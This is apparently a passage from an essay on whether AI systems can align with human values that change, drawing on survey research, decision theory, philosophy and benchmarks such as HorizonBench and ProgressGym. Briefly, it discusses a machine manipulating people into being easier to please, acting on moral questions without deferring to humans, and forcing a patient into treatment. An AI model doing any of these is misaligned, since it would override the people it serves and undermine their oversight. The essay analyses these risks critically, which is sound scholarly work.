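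Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when the choice was difficult and when they took more features into account.

Variation on this scale can look like mass conversion. Suppose a thousand people have settled views, half on each side, and each gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If a researcher interviews them twice, about 180 will give different answers, although nobody has changed their mind. The totals will stay at about 500 each because the errors in each direction cancel out. A four-point shift in a large national survey can therefore be real even if a much larger share of individuals appear to switch. But the researcher cannot identify the converts by looking for people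 whose answers changed.

In the kidney study, many participants based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have become tired and started ignoring information, or they may have worked out, by making dozens of choices, which features really mattered to them. A machine that allocates kidneys should reflect the second kind of change but not the first, yet both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices.

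The 153 of 404 participants with the least stable answers were also the hardest to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. For the least stable group, the model also tended to become less accurate as time passed after training. If a demonstration about organ donation had taken place halfway through the study, it would have been easy to credit it with changes that were already happening.

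A more basic possibility is that some people have no preference until someone asks. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research in psychology and political science to apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

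Others have mixed considerations and answer according to whichever comes to mind. Someone asked about the police might think of a burglary the police solved or of a video of an officer kneeling on a man's neck. In June 2020 the video was much more likely to come to mind. As news coverage shifted to other topics, other thoughts would return and the person's answers would drift back, much as White Americans' answers did. These shifts could happen without any change in the person's values.

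Such answers can affect what a machine learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

Removing inconsistent people, however, risks removing those whom a protest has truly persuaded. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference, and a convert would fail that test if researchers compared her answers from before and after the protest. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest checking whether people give the same answer when the wording changes, and whether their answers predict what they do. A convert could pass both of those checks, so they are better suited to a period of moral change.

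### Has a changed answer come from a changed value?

The protest studies mostly used questions that other researchers had written for other purposes. A person could change their answer to nearly all of these questions without changing their values.

| Study | What the survey asked | What could change the answer besides values |
|---|---|---|
| Madestam and colleagues | Whether Americans have less freedom than in 2008 | Beliefs, since the question is about a fact |
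| Madestam and colleagues | Whether to raise taxes on incomes above $250,000 | Beliefs about how the tax would affect jobs |
| Reny and Newman | How much discrimination Black Americans face | Beliefs, since the question is about a fact |
| Reny and Newman | How favourably people view the police | Beliefs about how officers behave |
| Gethin and Pons | Whether people would consider voting for Donald Trump | Which issue they have in mind |

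The tax question comes closest to measuring values, because people who agree on the economics can still disagree about what the rich owe everyone else. But the survey did not measure whether respondents agreed on the economics.

Random variation in the weather can show that larger rallies caused more people to oppose the tax, but not which part of the rally had this effect. A rally offers information, company, slogans and moral argument all at once, and rain reduces the audience for all of them. Panel surveys follow individuals, so they can show that a particular person changed her answer and kept to the new one. They don't establish what caused the change or which of the six mechanisms described earlier was at work.

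A better study would combine the two. Researchers would interview the same people several times before a protest, to learn how much their answers usually vary, and again a year or more afterwards, when news coverage had faded. They would use the secret ballots and factual questions that would help in the pool town, and add a choice that requires a sacrifice. A convert in that town might be a resident who never believed the rumour about disease and who votes, a year after the sit-in, to admit the workers even though her fees will go up.

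Her vote would be much stronger evidence of a changed value than anything in the existing studies. But it would not show whether the sit-in had given her a new value or helped her recognise what an older one required.

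## Can every change of values be described as one fixed preference?

Defenders of a fixed target can reply that the resident who votes to admit the farm workers never changed her values. Perhaps she always cared about fairness, and the sit-in showed her what fairness required. If every apparent change of values can be described this way, the assistance game can keep its constant θ, and designers only have to define θ more generally.

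The defenders are right in a mathematical sense. A 2024 proof shows that once someone has decided how to judge a history in which values change, a single fixed reward can reproduce the best behaviour in any model where they do. But the proof does not help anyone make that decision. Economists and philosophers have suggested basing it on people's deepest tastes, their preferences about whole lives, what they would want under ideal conditions, or moral truth.

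### Tastes that never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They advised economists to look for the cause of a change in behaviour in prices or incomes, defined broadly to include people's time and skills.

Music is one of Stigler and Becker's examples. The more good music people hear, the more they tend to want, which looks like a change of taste. In Stigler and Becker's model, people want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill, and listening increases their skill. Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 3 to a woman and an hour of other leisure is worth 5. As a beginner she gets one unit from an hour at a concert, so she does something else. After a year of lessons she gets two units,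 so the concert is worth 6 and she goes, though she values each unit of appreciation the same as before.

Heroin works the other way. Each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so a user whose desire for euphoria is constant may take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

The sit-in could have worked like the music lessons. Perhaps the resident always valued fellow feeling, and meeting the farm workers gave her the skill to feel it for them.

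Stigler and Becker write that their thesis of constant tastes "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it helps to explain. That is a reasonable standard for an economist, but a machine has to act on whatever fixed preference it infers, and the same behaviour can fit several. One designer might write that the resident always wanted to treat her equals fairly, and that the sit-in taught her to see the workers as equals, while another might write that she always wanted to share the outlook of people she admired, and that the sit-in gave her new people to admire. Both descriptions fit ten petitions to keep the ban followed by ten to lift it. If she wanted to agree with people she admired, she was getting what she wanted all along, but if she wanted fairness, she was making a mistake for ten years, and a machine could have helped by introducing her to the workers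 sooner.

Assuming that tastes are constant also gives us no way to judge moral progress. Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if consuming something now makes it easier to enjoy later. By that definition, a habit of despising farm workers would be beneficial if it became more enjoyable with practice.

### Preferences about whole lives

A constant θ can describe Harriet valuing paperclips differently on weekdays and weekends, and the same method extends to a whole life. Wright describes Russell's aim as satisfying preferences over complete future lives. A complete life includes its changes of mind, so one fixed ranking could place a life in which someone comes to oppose slavery above one in which she never does.

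Such a ranking can also take account of the order of events. One person might trade in slaves for ten years and then campaign against the trade for ten, while another does the reverse. Both spend the same time on each activity, but most people would think the first life went better. Adding up how good each moment was would leave out this difference.

But people's rankings of whole lives change too. In *Prudence*, Bricker (2014) imagines a man who achieves all the goals he set in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust and thinks he wasted his best years. His younger and older selves disagree about the same life. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that every evaluation comes from the perspective of a particular moment, so nobody can judge a life from outside time.

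Defenders can instead look for the constant in meta-preferences. Suppose the resident always wanted to hold whatever view she would reach after listening to everyone the ban affects. She signs to keep the ban because she has not yet heard the workers, and signs to lift it once she has. Her preference about how to form opinions stays the same. This account of protest is attractive because it makes the sit-in part of a process she already endorsed. It also explains why she could welcome the sit-in but object to a machine that changed her mind by hypnosis.

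However, movements can change people's ideas about how to form opinions. Eighteenth-century Britons' new respect for strong feeling may have changed both what they thought of slavery and how they thought people should judge it. A defender of the fixed-preference view could then appeal to a still higher preference about how to choose ways of forming opinions, but that preference might change too.

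Carroll and colleagues summarise the economist David George's answer to this regress. He argues that most changes affect only ordinary preferences. Even when higher preferences change, he says, they can still serve as a standard as long as they do not change together with the ordinary ones. That probably covers most changes of taste, but it is less helpful for abolition, where both kinds of preference may well have changed together.

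### A proof that a fixed reward exists

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, study these questions with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step of a DR-MDP, the world is in a state s, the person has a reward parameter θ, and the machine takes an action. Given these, a transition rule sets the probability of each possible next state and next θ, so the action can affect both. Each θ has its own reward function.

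A history, written ξ, lists every state, θ and action from start to finish. A scoring rule U gives each history a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that for any such model and any U, there is an ordinary decision model with one fixed reward function in which exactly the same policies are best.

Suppose an assistant advises the resident on two decisions: whether to spend Saturday hearing the workers speak, and which petition to sign the following week. If she goes, she will come to oppose the ban. By her old values, signing to keep the ban is worth 1 and signing to lift it is worth −1. By her new values, they are worth −2 and 2. Giving up her Saturday is worth −0.5 by either set of values. Designers could score the four possible histories by the values she starts with or by those she has when she signs.

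| History | Score by her old values | Score by her values when she signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stays home, signs to keep the ban | 1 | 1 |
| Stays home, signs to lift it | −1 | −1 |
| Hears the workers, signs to keep it | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Hears the workers, signs to lift it | −1.5 | 1.5 |

To prove the theorem, Carroll and colleagues construct the ordinary model from the dynamic one. They replace each state with a record of everything that has happened so far, including every θ. After each action, the model adds the action and its results to the record, and those results have the same probabilities as before. The reward is zero until the last step, when the record is complete and the reward equals U(ξ).

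In both models, a given policy now produces each history with the same probability, and each history has the same total score. Every policy therefore has the same expected score in both, so the same policies are best.

In the example, a completed record might show that the resident heard the workers, came to oppose the ban and signed to lift it. The final reward for this record is −1.5 if the designers use her old values and 1.5 if they use her values when she signs. The reward function is fixed either way, but the best plan is for her to stay home and sign to keep the ban if they use her old values, and to hear the workers and sign to lift it if they use her values when she signs.

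The theorem shows that a fixed reward can represent the resident's change of mind if it depends on the whole history, including what she valued at each point, rather than only on who may use the pool. The theorem does not determine which scoring rule to use, because it holds whether the rule rewards every change of mind, penalises every change, or counts only something unrelated to her values.

A fixed reward of this kind also differs greatly from the θ of the standard assistance game. The constructed record includes θ at every step, but the machine in an assistance game cannot see θ, so it would have to keep inferring a changing quantity. If U replaced θ as the hidden constant, the resident would have to know from the start how she ranked every possible history, including those with protests that nobody had yet imagined. Even if she only chose between two petitions once a year, there would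 be more than a million possible histories after twenty years.

A simpler idea is to treat the resident's values as part of the state of the world and let one reward function depend on both. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either makes a controversial choice implicitly or leaves open which of her values should be used to judge each event. The natural choice is to score each moment by the values she has at that moment, but that is only one of eight scoring rules they compare, and it can reward a machine for making people easier to please.

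Her judgements show why the decision matters. Before Saturday she resents the idea of listening to the workers, and afterwards she is glad she did. People also have preferences about times when their values will be different. Someone may dread being manipulated, even though she knows she would not mind afterwards.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can rationally choose experiences, such as having a child, that they cannot fully imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Normally, a person chooses by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would value it. Here she can't fully imagine one of the outcomes, and her future self, who will live with it, may not share her current values. Carroll and colleagues report Paul's conclusion that decisions that change the self have no rational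 basis.

If that is right, the resident has no rational way to decide whether to hear the workers, at least if the decision depends on what she will come to value. She could still choose to hear them for other reasons, for example because she thinks she owes it to them.

Richard Pettigrew disagrees with Paul. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. This amounts to a scoring rule of the kind Theorem 2 requires. If the resident gives her new values a weight of w and her old values 1 − w, going on Saturday and signing to lift the ban scores 2w − (1 − w) − 0.5, or 3w − 1.5. If she stays home, her new self never exists, so only her old values count, and signing to keep the ban scores 1. She should go only if w is above about 0.83.

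The answer changes if the person she might have become also counts. If she stays home, signing to keep the ban then scores 1 − 3w, and signing to lift it scores 3w − 1. With any w above a third, her best plan is to stay home and sign to lift the ban, for the sake of a self who will never exist. This seems wrong, but leaving out possible selves is uncomfortable too, because a machine could then avoid an objection by making sure that the person who would have raised it never exists.

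Paul was not persuaded by Pettigrew's framework. Carroll and colleagues think it is a significant step forward, but point out that a person who resets her weights at every decision may not follow her own plans. Suppose the resident always gives her present self a weight of 0.7 and her other self 0.3. Before Saturday, signing to keep the ban scores 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1, and signing to lift it −0.1, so she plans to sign to keep it if she goes. Once she has heard the workers, her new self gets the 0.7 and her old self the 0.3. Signing to keep the ban now scores −1.1 and signing to lift it 1.1, so she abandons her plan.

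Carroll and colleagues also question whether the weights a person gives her different selves are separate from her values. Someone who hates the thought of becoming a bigot presumably already gives that future self very little weight. She may be right to do so, but a bigot could give just as little weight to a future self who is tolerant.

### What people would want under ideal conditions

Many philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between a person's actual selves by asking what an improved version of her would want. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. It starts from ordinary mistakes, like one described in a LessWrong essay by crazy88 and a co-author. Someone wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, but it contains bleach. If he knew that, he wouldn't want to drink it.

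Roderick Firth (1952) described an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything and judges impartially. Peter Railton (1986) instead used an improved version of the person concerned, and held that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Railton refers to the actual self because a fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. For example, someone who already knows when every film starts has no wish to look up the times, but may still want their less informed self to do so.

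The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adapted the idea for machines in 2004. He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. A machine would act on these wishes where they agree. A comment on the LessWrong essay describes how this might work. The machine would model how a person makes decisions, separate her basic values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again.

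Idealised preferences would give a fixed-θ machine both a target and a standard of moral progress. A movement would make progress if it brought people's actual preferences closer to their idealised ones, while a propagandist would move them further away. If Britons in 1780 would have rejected slavery after learning everything and reflecting for long enough, abolition changed their actual preferences but not θ, which represents their idealised ones.

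This works only if ideal conditions lead to one answer, and the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that they may not. A person's outlook changes over time, so the idealised versions of the resident at thirty and at sixty may give conflicting advice. Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another properly. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he recalls his example of a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many times can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

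*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, describes two ways an ideal judge might try to gather the experience. She could live one life after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But recalling a life from a new outlook is different from living it, and Sobel thinks the shock of recovering so many memories might drive her mad.

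The order of experiences could matter for moral questions too. If hearing the farm workers first makes the resident distrust the council, while hearing the council first makes her distrust the workers, then her values depend on the order even though she ends up with the same information. Just ten such experiences can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, and "full information" does not specify which one to use.

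Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no neutral judge could compare certain lives. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati contrasts choosing between such lives with choosing ice cream. Tasting licorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes much, so she can then compare it with peach. But a person choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, a judge would have to be so changeable that she had no stable personality from which to prefer either.

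Rosati also asked why an actual person should care what her ideal self wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her would like it. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about who to become are part of what motivates her now. Wanting to be a just man may therefore give a slaveholder a reason to listen to a better-informed version of himself, a reason he would lack without that ideal.

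Other defenders reply that the critics ask for too much precision. *Against utilitarianism* describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who argues that a judge could rank lives accurately, though not with perfect precision, by comparing them in pairs. Anton Tupa argues that a judge could know the relevant facts about a life without adopting its outlook. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This definition makes the ideal self less alien, but it might leave out whatever a movement would have taught her.

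crazy88 and the co-author offer a parliament. A machine would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to live every life, which avoids the problems with memory. They also argue that a machine needs only a reasonably accurate guide to what people value, not a definition of value that works in every case.

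A parliament would be a sensible way of handling disagreement, but the result would depend on its members and rules. If 60 per cent of the resident's possible selves opposed the ban, the parliament would lift it under a simple majority rule but keep it under a two-thirds rule. crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge that picking members at random could fill the parliament with versions driven mad by their experiences. If the versions disagree, the designers must choose the rules that decide between them, much as they must choose U in Theorem 2.

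They also have to decide whether the ideal conditions include protest. Condorcet was well informed and reflective, yet he wanted to free enslaved people only gradually. If Anderson is right about the limits of reasoning alone, more facts and more time to think might not have changed his mind. Under the ideal conditions, he would also have to face the demands of the people whose freedom he wanted to delay. Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up further together may allow for this, but it leaves open who could make demands on whom.

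Even if there were a single right answer, a machine might be unable to find it. Carroll and colleagues see two possible methods. The machine could infer people's values from their biased behaviour, but no general method can separate biases from values. Or it could put people into the ideal state and ask them, but nobody can reach a state like the one Firth describes.

Acting on a guess would also be risky. Wright imagines a patient who knows a treatment would be good for her but refuses it because she fears the pain. A machine that believed she "really" wanted the treatment might force or manipulate her into having it. Wright thinks the machine should first respect her refusal and then help her overcome her fear.

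### A moral truth for movements to discover

The philosopher David Enoch thinks idealising people's desires makes sense only if there is something independent of those desires to track. Sobel discusses Enoch's example of a watch. People change the battery because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the correct time, a new battery would not make it more correct. Enoch argues that, in the same way, there is no reason to improve people's desires if desires are what make things good.

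Sobel replies that better information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. In a careful ice cream test, the taster cleanses her palate and tries the flavours in varying orders, even though nobody thinks there is a correct favourite apart from the one she likes. This seems a good answer for ice cream, where the tests leave the taster's preferences largely unchanged. It is weaker for experiences that change the person who is judging, and Sobel accepts that serious objections to informed-desire theories remain.

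One could instead accept Enoch's argument and aim directly at the independent truth. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a form of moral realism on which there are facts about value beyond the facts of the natural world. On this view, slavery was wrong in 1780 and would have been wrong even if fully informed Britons had approved of it. The abolitionists discovered this, or persuaded others of it, and θ stayed constant because it never described anyone's state of mind.

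This gives moral progress a clear meaning, as movement towards the truth, and takes protesters' arguments seriously as arguments. But the target is no longer anyone's preference. James Griffin held that it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable or good (Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). A machine that aimed at the good would have to treat people's desires as fallible signs of it.

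In the standard game the human knows θ, which is why the machine benefits from deferring to her. If θ is a moral truth, she may be as uncertain as the machine. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth 30 if right and −20 if wrong, with even odds. Acting at once has an expected value of 5. If the machine lets people decide and they judge correctly with probability q, the expected value is 25q − 10. Deferring is better than acting at once only if q is above 0.6. When Robbie asks Harriet whether she wants a hotel room, q is probably close to 1. Given how long most societies accepted slavery, a machine might well put q below 0.6 for moral questions and so act without asking.

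Protest would also become evidence about ethics rather than about what the protesters want. To know how much weight to give it, the machine would need to know how often protesters are right. Organised campaigning doesn't show which movements are right, since the women who opposed suffrage in Massachusetts also held meetings and wrote petitions. The machine couldn't learn from past movements either, because it would already need to know the moral truth to tell which of them had been right.

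## Can an AI follow values that change without its influence?

A machine can follow changing values fairly well if it expects them to change and its actions don't affect how they change. This approach lets θ vary over time, so nobody has to find fixed preferences behind people's changes of mind. But a machine that follows a society's values will also follow them when they get worse, and it will support a movement's cause only once the movement has won most people over.

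### How quickly should a machine change its estimate?

In an invented example, a society holds either value A or value B, and a machine receives one signal at a time, such as a petition or a vote. Each signal is twice as likely to favour the value the society holds as the other value. The first 100 signals all favour A.

A machine that assumes values never change starts with even odds. It doubles the odds of A with every signal for A and halves them with every signal for B. After 100 signals for A, it needs 100 signals for B to return to even odds, just as the machine that watched the town's ten quiet years needed as much contrary evidence as it had already seen.

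A second machine allows a 1 per cent chance before each signal that the society has switched from one value to the other. If p is its probability that the society holds A, it updates p in two steps:

- It allows for a switch, which changes p to 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p).
- It converts the result to odds, then doubles them if the signal favours A or halves them if it favours B.

This machine's confidence in A levels off at about 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1. At that point, allowing for a possible switch halves the odds to about 49.5 to 1, and the next signal for A doubles them back. When the signals start to favour B, its confidence in A falls quickly.

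| Signals for B in a row | Probability that the society holds A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 90.8% |
| 3 | 81.8% |
| 4 | 68.4% |
| 5 | 51.5% |
| 6 | 34.7% |

After six signals, the second machine thinks B more likely. It can also conclude that the society has changed, which the first machine cannot.

Real signals would be mixed, but the first machine would be just as slow. If 67 of the first 100 signals favoured A, A would be ahead by 34. After a switch, about two in three signals would favour B, so the machine would need about 102 more to return to even odds.

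The second machine is faster but easier to mislead. If the society still holds A, each signal has a one in three chance of favouring B, and six such signals in a row, enough to change the machine's estimate, will occur about once in every 1,100 signals. Lowering the assumed chance of a switch to 0.1 per cent raises the required run to nine, which occurs by chance only about once in 30,000 signals, but it also makes the machine slower to detect a real change. Neither setting offers much protection if an organised group can produce signals at will.

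It is also not obvious how designers should choose the rate. Someone who estimated it in 1780 from the long history of slavery would have chosen a very low one, just before British opinion began to turn against the practice.

A machine that expects values to change may still miss the change if it learns only about the options it tries. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) gives an example with a learning method that discards old results. At first no option gives any reward, so the method tries them all equally often. When the rewards change, the option it happens to try next gives some reward, so the method favors that option and for many rounds never tries the one that has become the best. Similarly, a machine that runs a swimming pool and never opens it to farm workers could fail to discover that residents no longer mind.

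### A guarantee for preferences that change on their own

In the online assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person's preference can change from round to round. In each round, she sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

Suppose that each morning a woman wants tea, coffee or juice, and she can communicate with her assistant only by putting out a red or a blue mug. They score 1 if the assistant makes the right drink and 0 otherwise. If they settle on red for tea and blue for coffee, they fail only when she wants juice. They have to learn a shared code, but the assistant does not have to predict what she will want, because she signals it with the mug.

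Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, the difference between what the pair earned and what they would have earned with the best single code in hindsight. Finding that code can take an impractical amount of computation, so they compare the pair's earnings with 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best code's total. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

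In their method, the person changes her code rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. Over T rounds, the pair's total shortfall from the 63 per cent target grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on how she will announce a new code, the bound falls to roughly the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Both limits keep shrinking as the number of rounds grows.

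These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that they can fail if each preference can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose an adversary who knows everything the pair have done so far chooses which drink the woman will want. For the pair to get a drink right more than half the time, there must be a mug to which the assistant responds with that drink more than half the time. The assistant can't respond to the same mug with each of two drinks more than half the time, so two mugs can cover at most two of the three drinks. The adversary can always pick a drink that isn't covered, and the pair will be right at most half the time on average.

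The best code in hindsight ignores whichever drink came up least often, so it is right on at least two-thirds of mornings. The pair therefore fall behind it by at least a sixth of a point per morning, or 100 points after 600 mornings, and practice does not help. With three drinks they can still reach the 63 per cent target, but with ten drinks and nine mugs they would miss it by about 0.07 points per morning.

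When people protest against a government's actions, preferences depend on earlier rounds. The teachers in Basel, for example, went on strike in 1959 because of how men had just voted. A machine that only observes a council banning farm workers from the pool can treat the residents' changing views as independent of its own behaviour, but a machine that enforces the ban can't, because the sit-in that changes their minds is a response to what it did.

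An AI may still succeed in some of these cases. The proof assumes an adversary who always picks the worst possible preference, but protesters are not trying to make their wishes impossible to guess, and people may respond to injustice in ways regular enough for a machine to learn. Another difficulty is that regret scores every alternative against the preferences that actually occurred. A policy of admitting the workers from the start would be scored partly by the values of residents whom the sit-in had persuaded, even though there would have been no sit-in under that policy.

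### How well do machines follow changing goals?

It can be hard for a machine to follow a goal even when the goal changes for no reason. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests this in a game on a 32 × 32 grid with blocks of three colours. At any time, one colour earns points and the other two lose them. A "leader", which stands for the human, knows which colour earns points, and a "follower" has to work it out by watching the leader. The rewarded colour changes about once every 48 steps.

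The researchers trained followers by trial and error, with a standard method called independent proximal policy optimisation. What the followers learned depended on the penalty for a mistake. The penalty for a wrong block was always 1 point.

| Points for a right block | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| 2 | 0 | To collect mostly right blocks, with some mistakes |
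| 1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

A simple hand-written rule did much better than any of the trained followers. It headed for the nearest block of whatever colour the leader had last collected. The rule works because the leader already knows about each change and acts on it. But after each change, the rule keeps collecting the old colour and losing points until the leader picks up a block of the new one.

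The comparison used one training run for each reward setting. Followers did about as badly when the goal never changed, so their failure reflects the difficulty of learning by trial and error when mistakes are heavily penalized as much as the difficulty of following a changing goal.

Language models start with far more knowledge of people, but they too tend to fall back on old preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated 360 users who talked to an assistant for six months. Some of their preferences changed after a life event, which the users mentioned without saying what they now wanted. For example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion became a chief executive and began to prefer direct advice. The models then chose which of five replies would suit the user best.

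The best of 25 models was right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations. Most were still fair. In a check of 60 cases, a majority of three human judges inferred the intended new preference from the old one and the event 86.7 per cent of the time.

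Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27 and 58 per cent on a sample of questions about changed preferences, even when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so the models had trouble inferring changes the user hadn't stated. Protesters usually say what they want, which should help such a model. But a movement depends for its majority on the bystanders that protesters persuade, and they often say nothing.

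To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. After 17.5 per cent of the events participants had planned, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, like that of the participants in the kidney study, but the finding suggests that an assistant should expect personal preferences to change within months.

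### Nine centuries of moral change

Moral change in a whole society is usually slower and harder to observe. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to let a machine learn from it. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and further trained Llama 3, a modern language model, on each century's text separately. The resulting models stood in for the people of nine centuries. Each model answered thousands of questions about morality and world views, and Qiu and colleagues condensed its answers into a profile of 19 numbers.

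They then set three tasks, in which a machine moves forward one century at a time:

- In Follow, it has to match the values of the current century.
- In Predict, it has to match the values of later centuries as well.
- In Coevolve, it also influences the simulated people, and its score depends on how close they stay to the path that history took.

The simplest method retrains the machine on each new century's preferences. The others extrapolate later preferences from earlier ones. Suppose the model for one century ranks the second of two answers higher, which counts as −1, and the model for the next ranks the first higher, which counts as +1. A straight line through these values gives +3 for the century after that, so the method trains on the preference for the first answer three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and extrapolates two centuries ahead.

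| Method | Follow (out of 8) | Predict (out of 45) | Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining each century | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curved extrapolation | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

These scores are for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without first training a separate reward model. Retraining scored highest on Predict, although it makes no predictions. With RLHF, however, curved extrapolation scored highest on both Follow and Predict. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

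The high scores on Follow are less impressive than they look, because on some groups of questions the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. A machine could score well there without changing at all. The similarity may be due more to how the models were made than to history. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and another modern model had cleaned up the historical documents and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model replied that kings are "often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

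Newer models avoid some of this contamination. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Talkie needs 1.14 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for later text, as one would expect if it has little information about the later world.

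But Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to a model of old books does not establish what people believed when the books were written, and *Chronologic* (2026) notes that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. Enslaved people in British colonies left far fewer books than their owners did, so a machine that learned eighteenth-century values from print would have given the enslaved very little weight.

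Surveys are more representative, though they cover only recent decades. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses successive rounds of the World Values Survey to forecast the attitudes of social groups in China and the United States. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests how well language models estimate survey answers, such as how justifiable adults in Argentina in 2017 would rate homosexuality on a scale from 1 to 10. It finds that the models are accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about change over time, which is what matters for following moral change.

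### Following decline, and arriving late

Qiu and colleagues argue that following people's values is not enough, because a machine that does only this tends to reinforce the status quo. They are concerned about value lock-in, a state in which present values stay in place and later revision is blocked, so they included Predict and Coevolve.

Both tasks, however, use later history as the standard of progress. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better. If a slave-owning empire had conquered the world in 1900, later texts would have reflected its values, and the machine that best predicted them would have scored highest. The two-value example has the same limitation, because the calculation does not change if A is opposition to slavery and B is acceptance of it. Six signals are enough to move the machine either way.

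British support for abolition both rose and fell. A machine that followed public support would have become less favourable to abolition in the years after the petitions of 1792, although slavery was as cruel as before. Some of the decline probably reflected fear rather than changed values, but the machine would have had to tell the two apart to avoid following the decline.

A machine that follows the majority also gives a movement no help when the movement most needs it. If support for women's suffrage among the Swiss men who voted rose steadily between the referendums of 1959 and 1971, it passed 50 per cent in 1965. A machine that perfectly tracked what most of these men wanted would have opposed suffrage until then and supported it afterwards, when the campaigners had already done the hardest part of their work. It could have supported suffrage decades earlier if it had counted women, but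 that would have required a decision about whose views to count, not better tracking.

Extrapolation solves the problem of delay only if the trend is already visible. The British slave trade was at its height when the campaign against it began, so a forecast based on the size of the trade would have predicted the wrong direction. Qiu and colleagues describe the emergence of new moral concepts as a basic difficulty for any method that learns from past data. In 1970, for example, no one could have extrapolated attitudes to "sexual harassment", because the term did not yet exist. The researchers suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy, beyond just following trends.

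Even a correct forecast can be hard to act on. Suppose the machine that runs the pool predicts that if the ban stays, the farm workers will stage a sit-in next year and most residents will turn against the ban. If it lifts the ban now to serve those future values, there will be no sit-in, and the residents may go on resenting the workers. Swimming alongside the workers might instead lead the residents to accept them, but then the machine would have caused the change.

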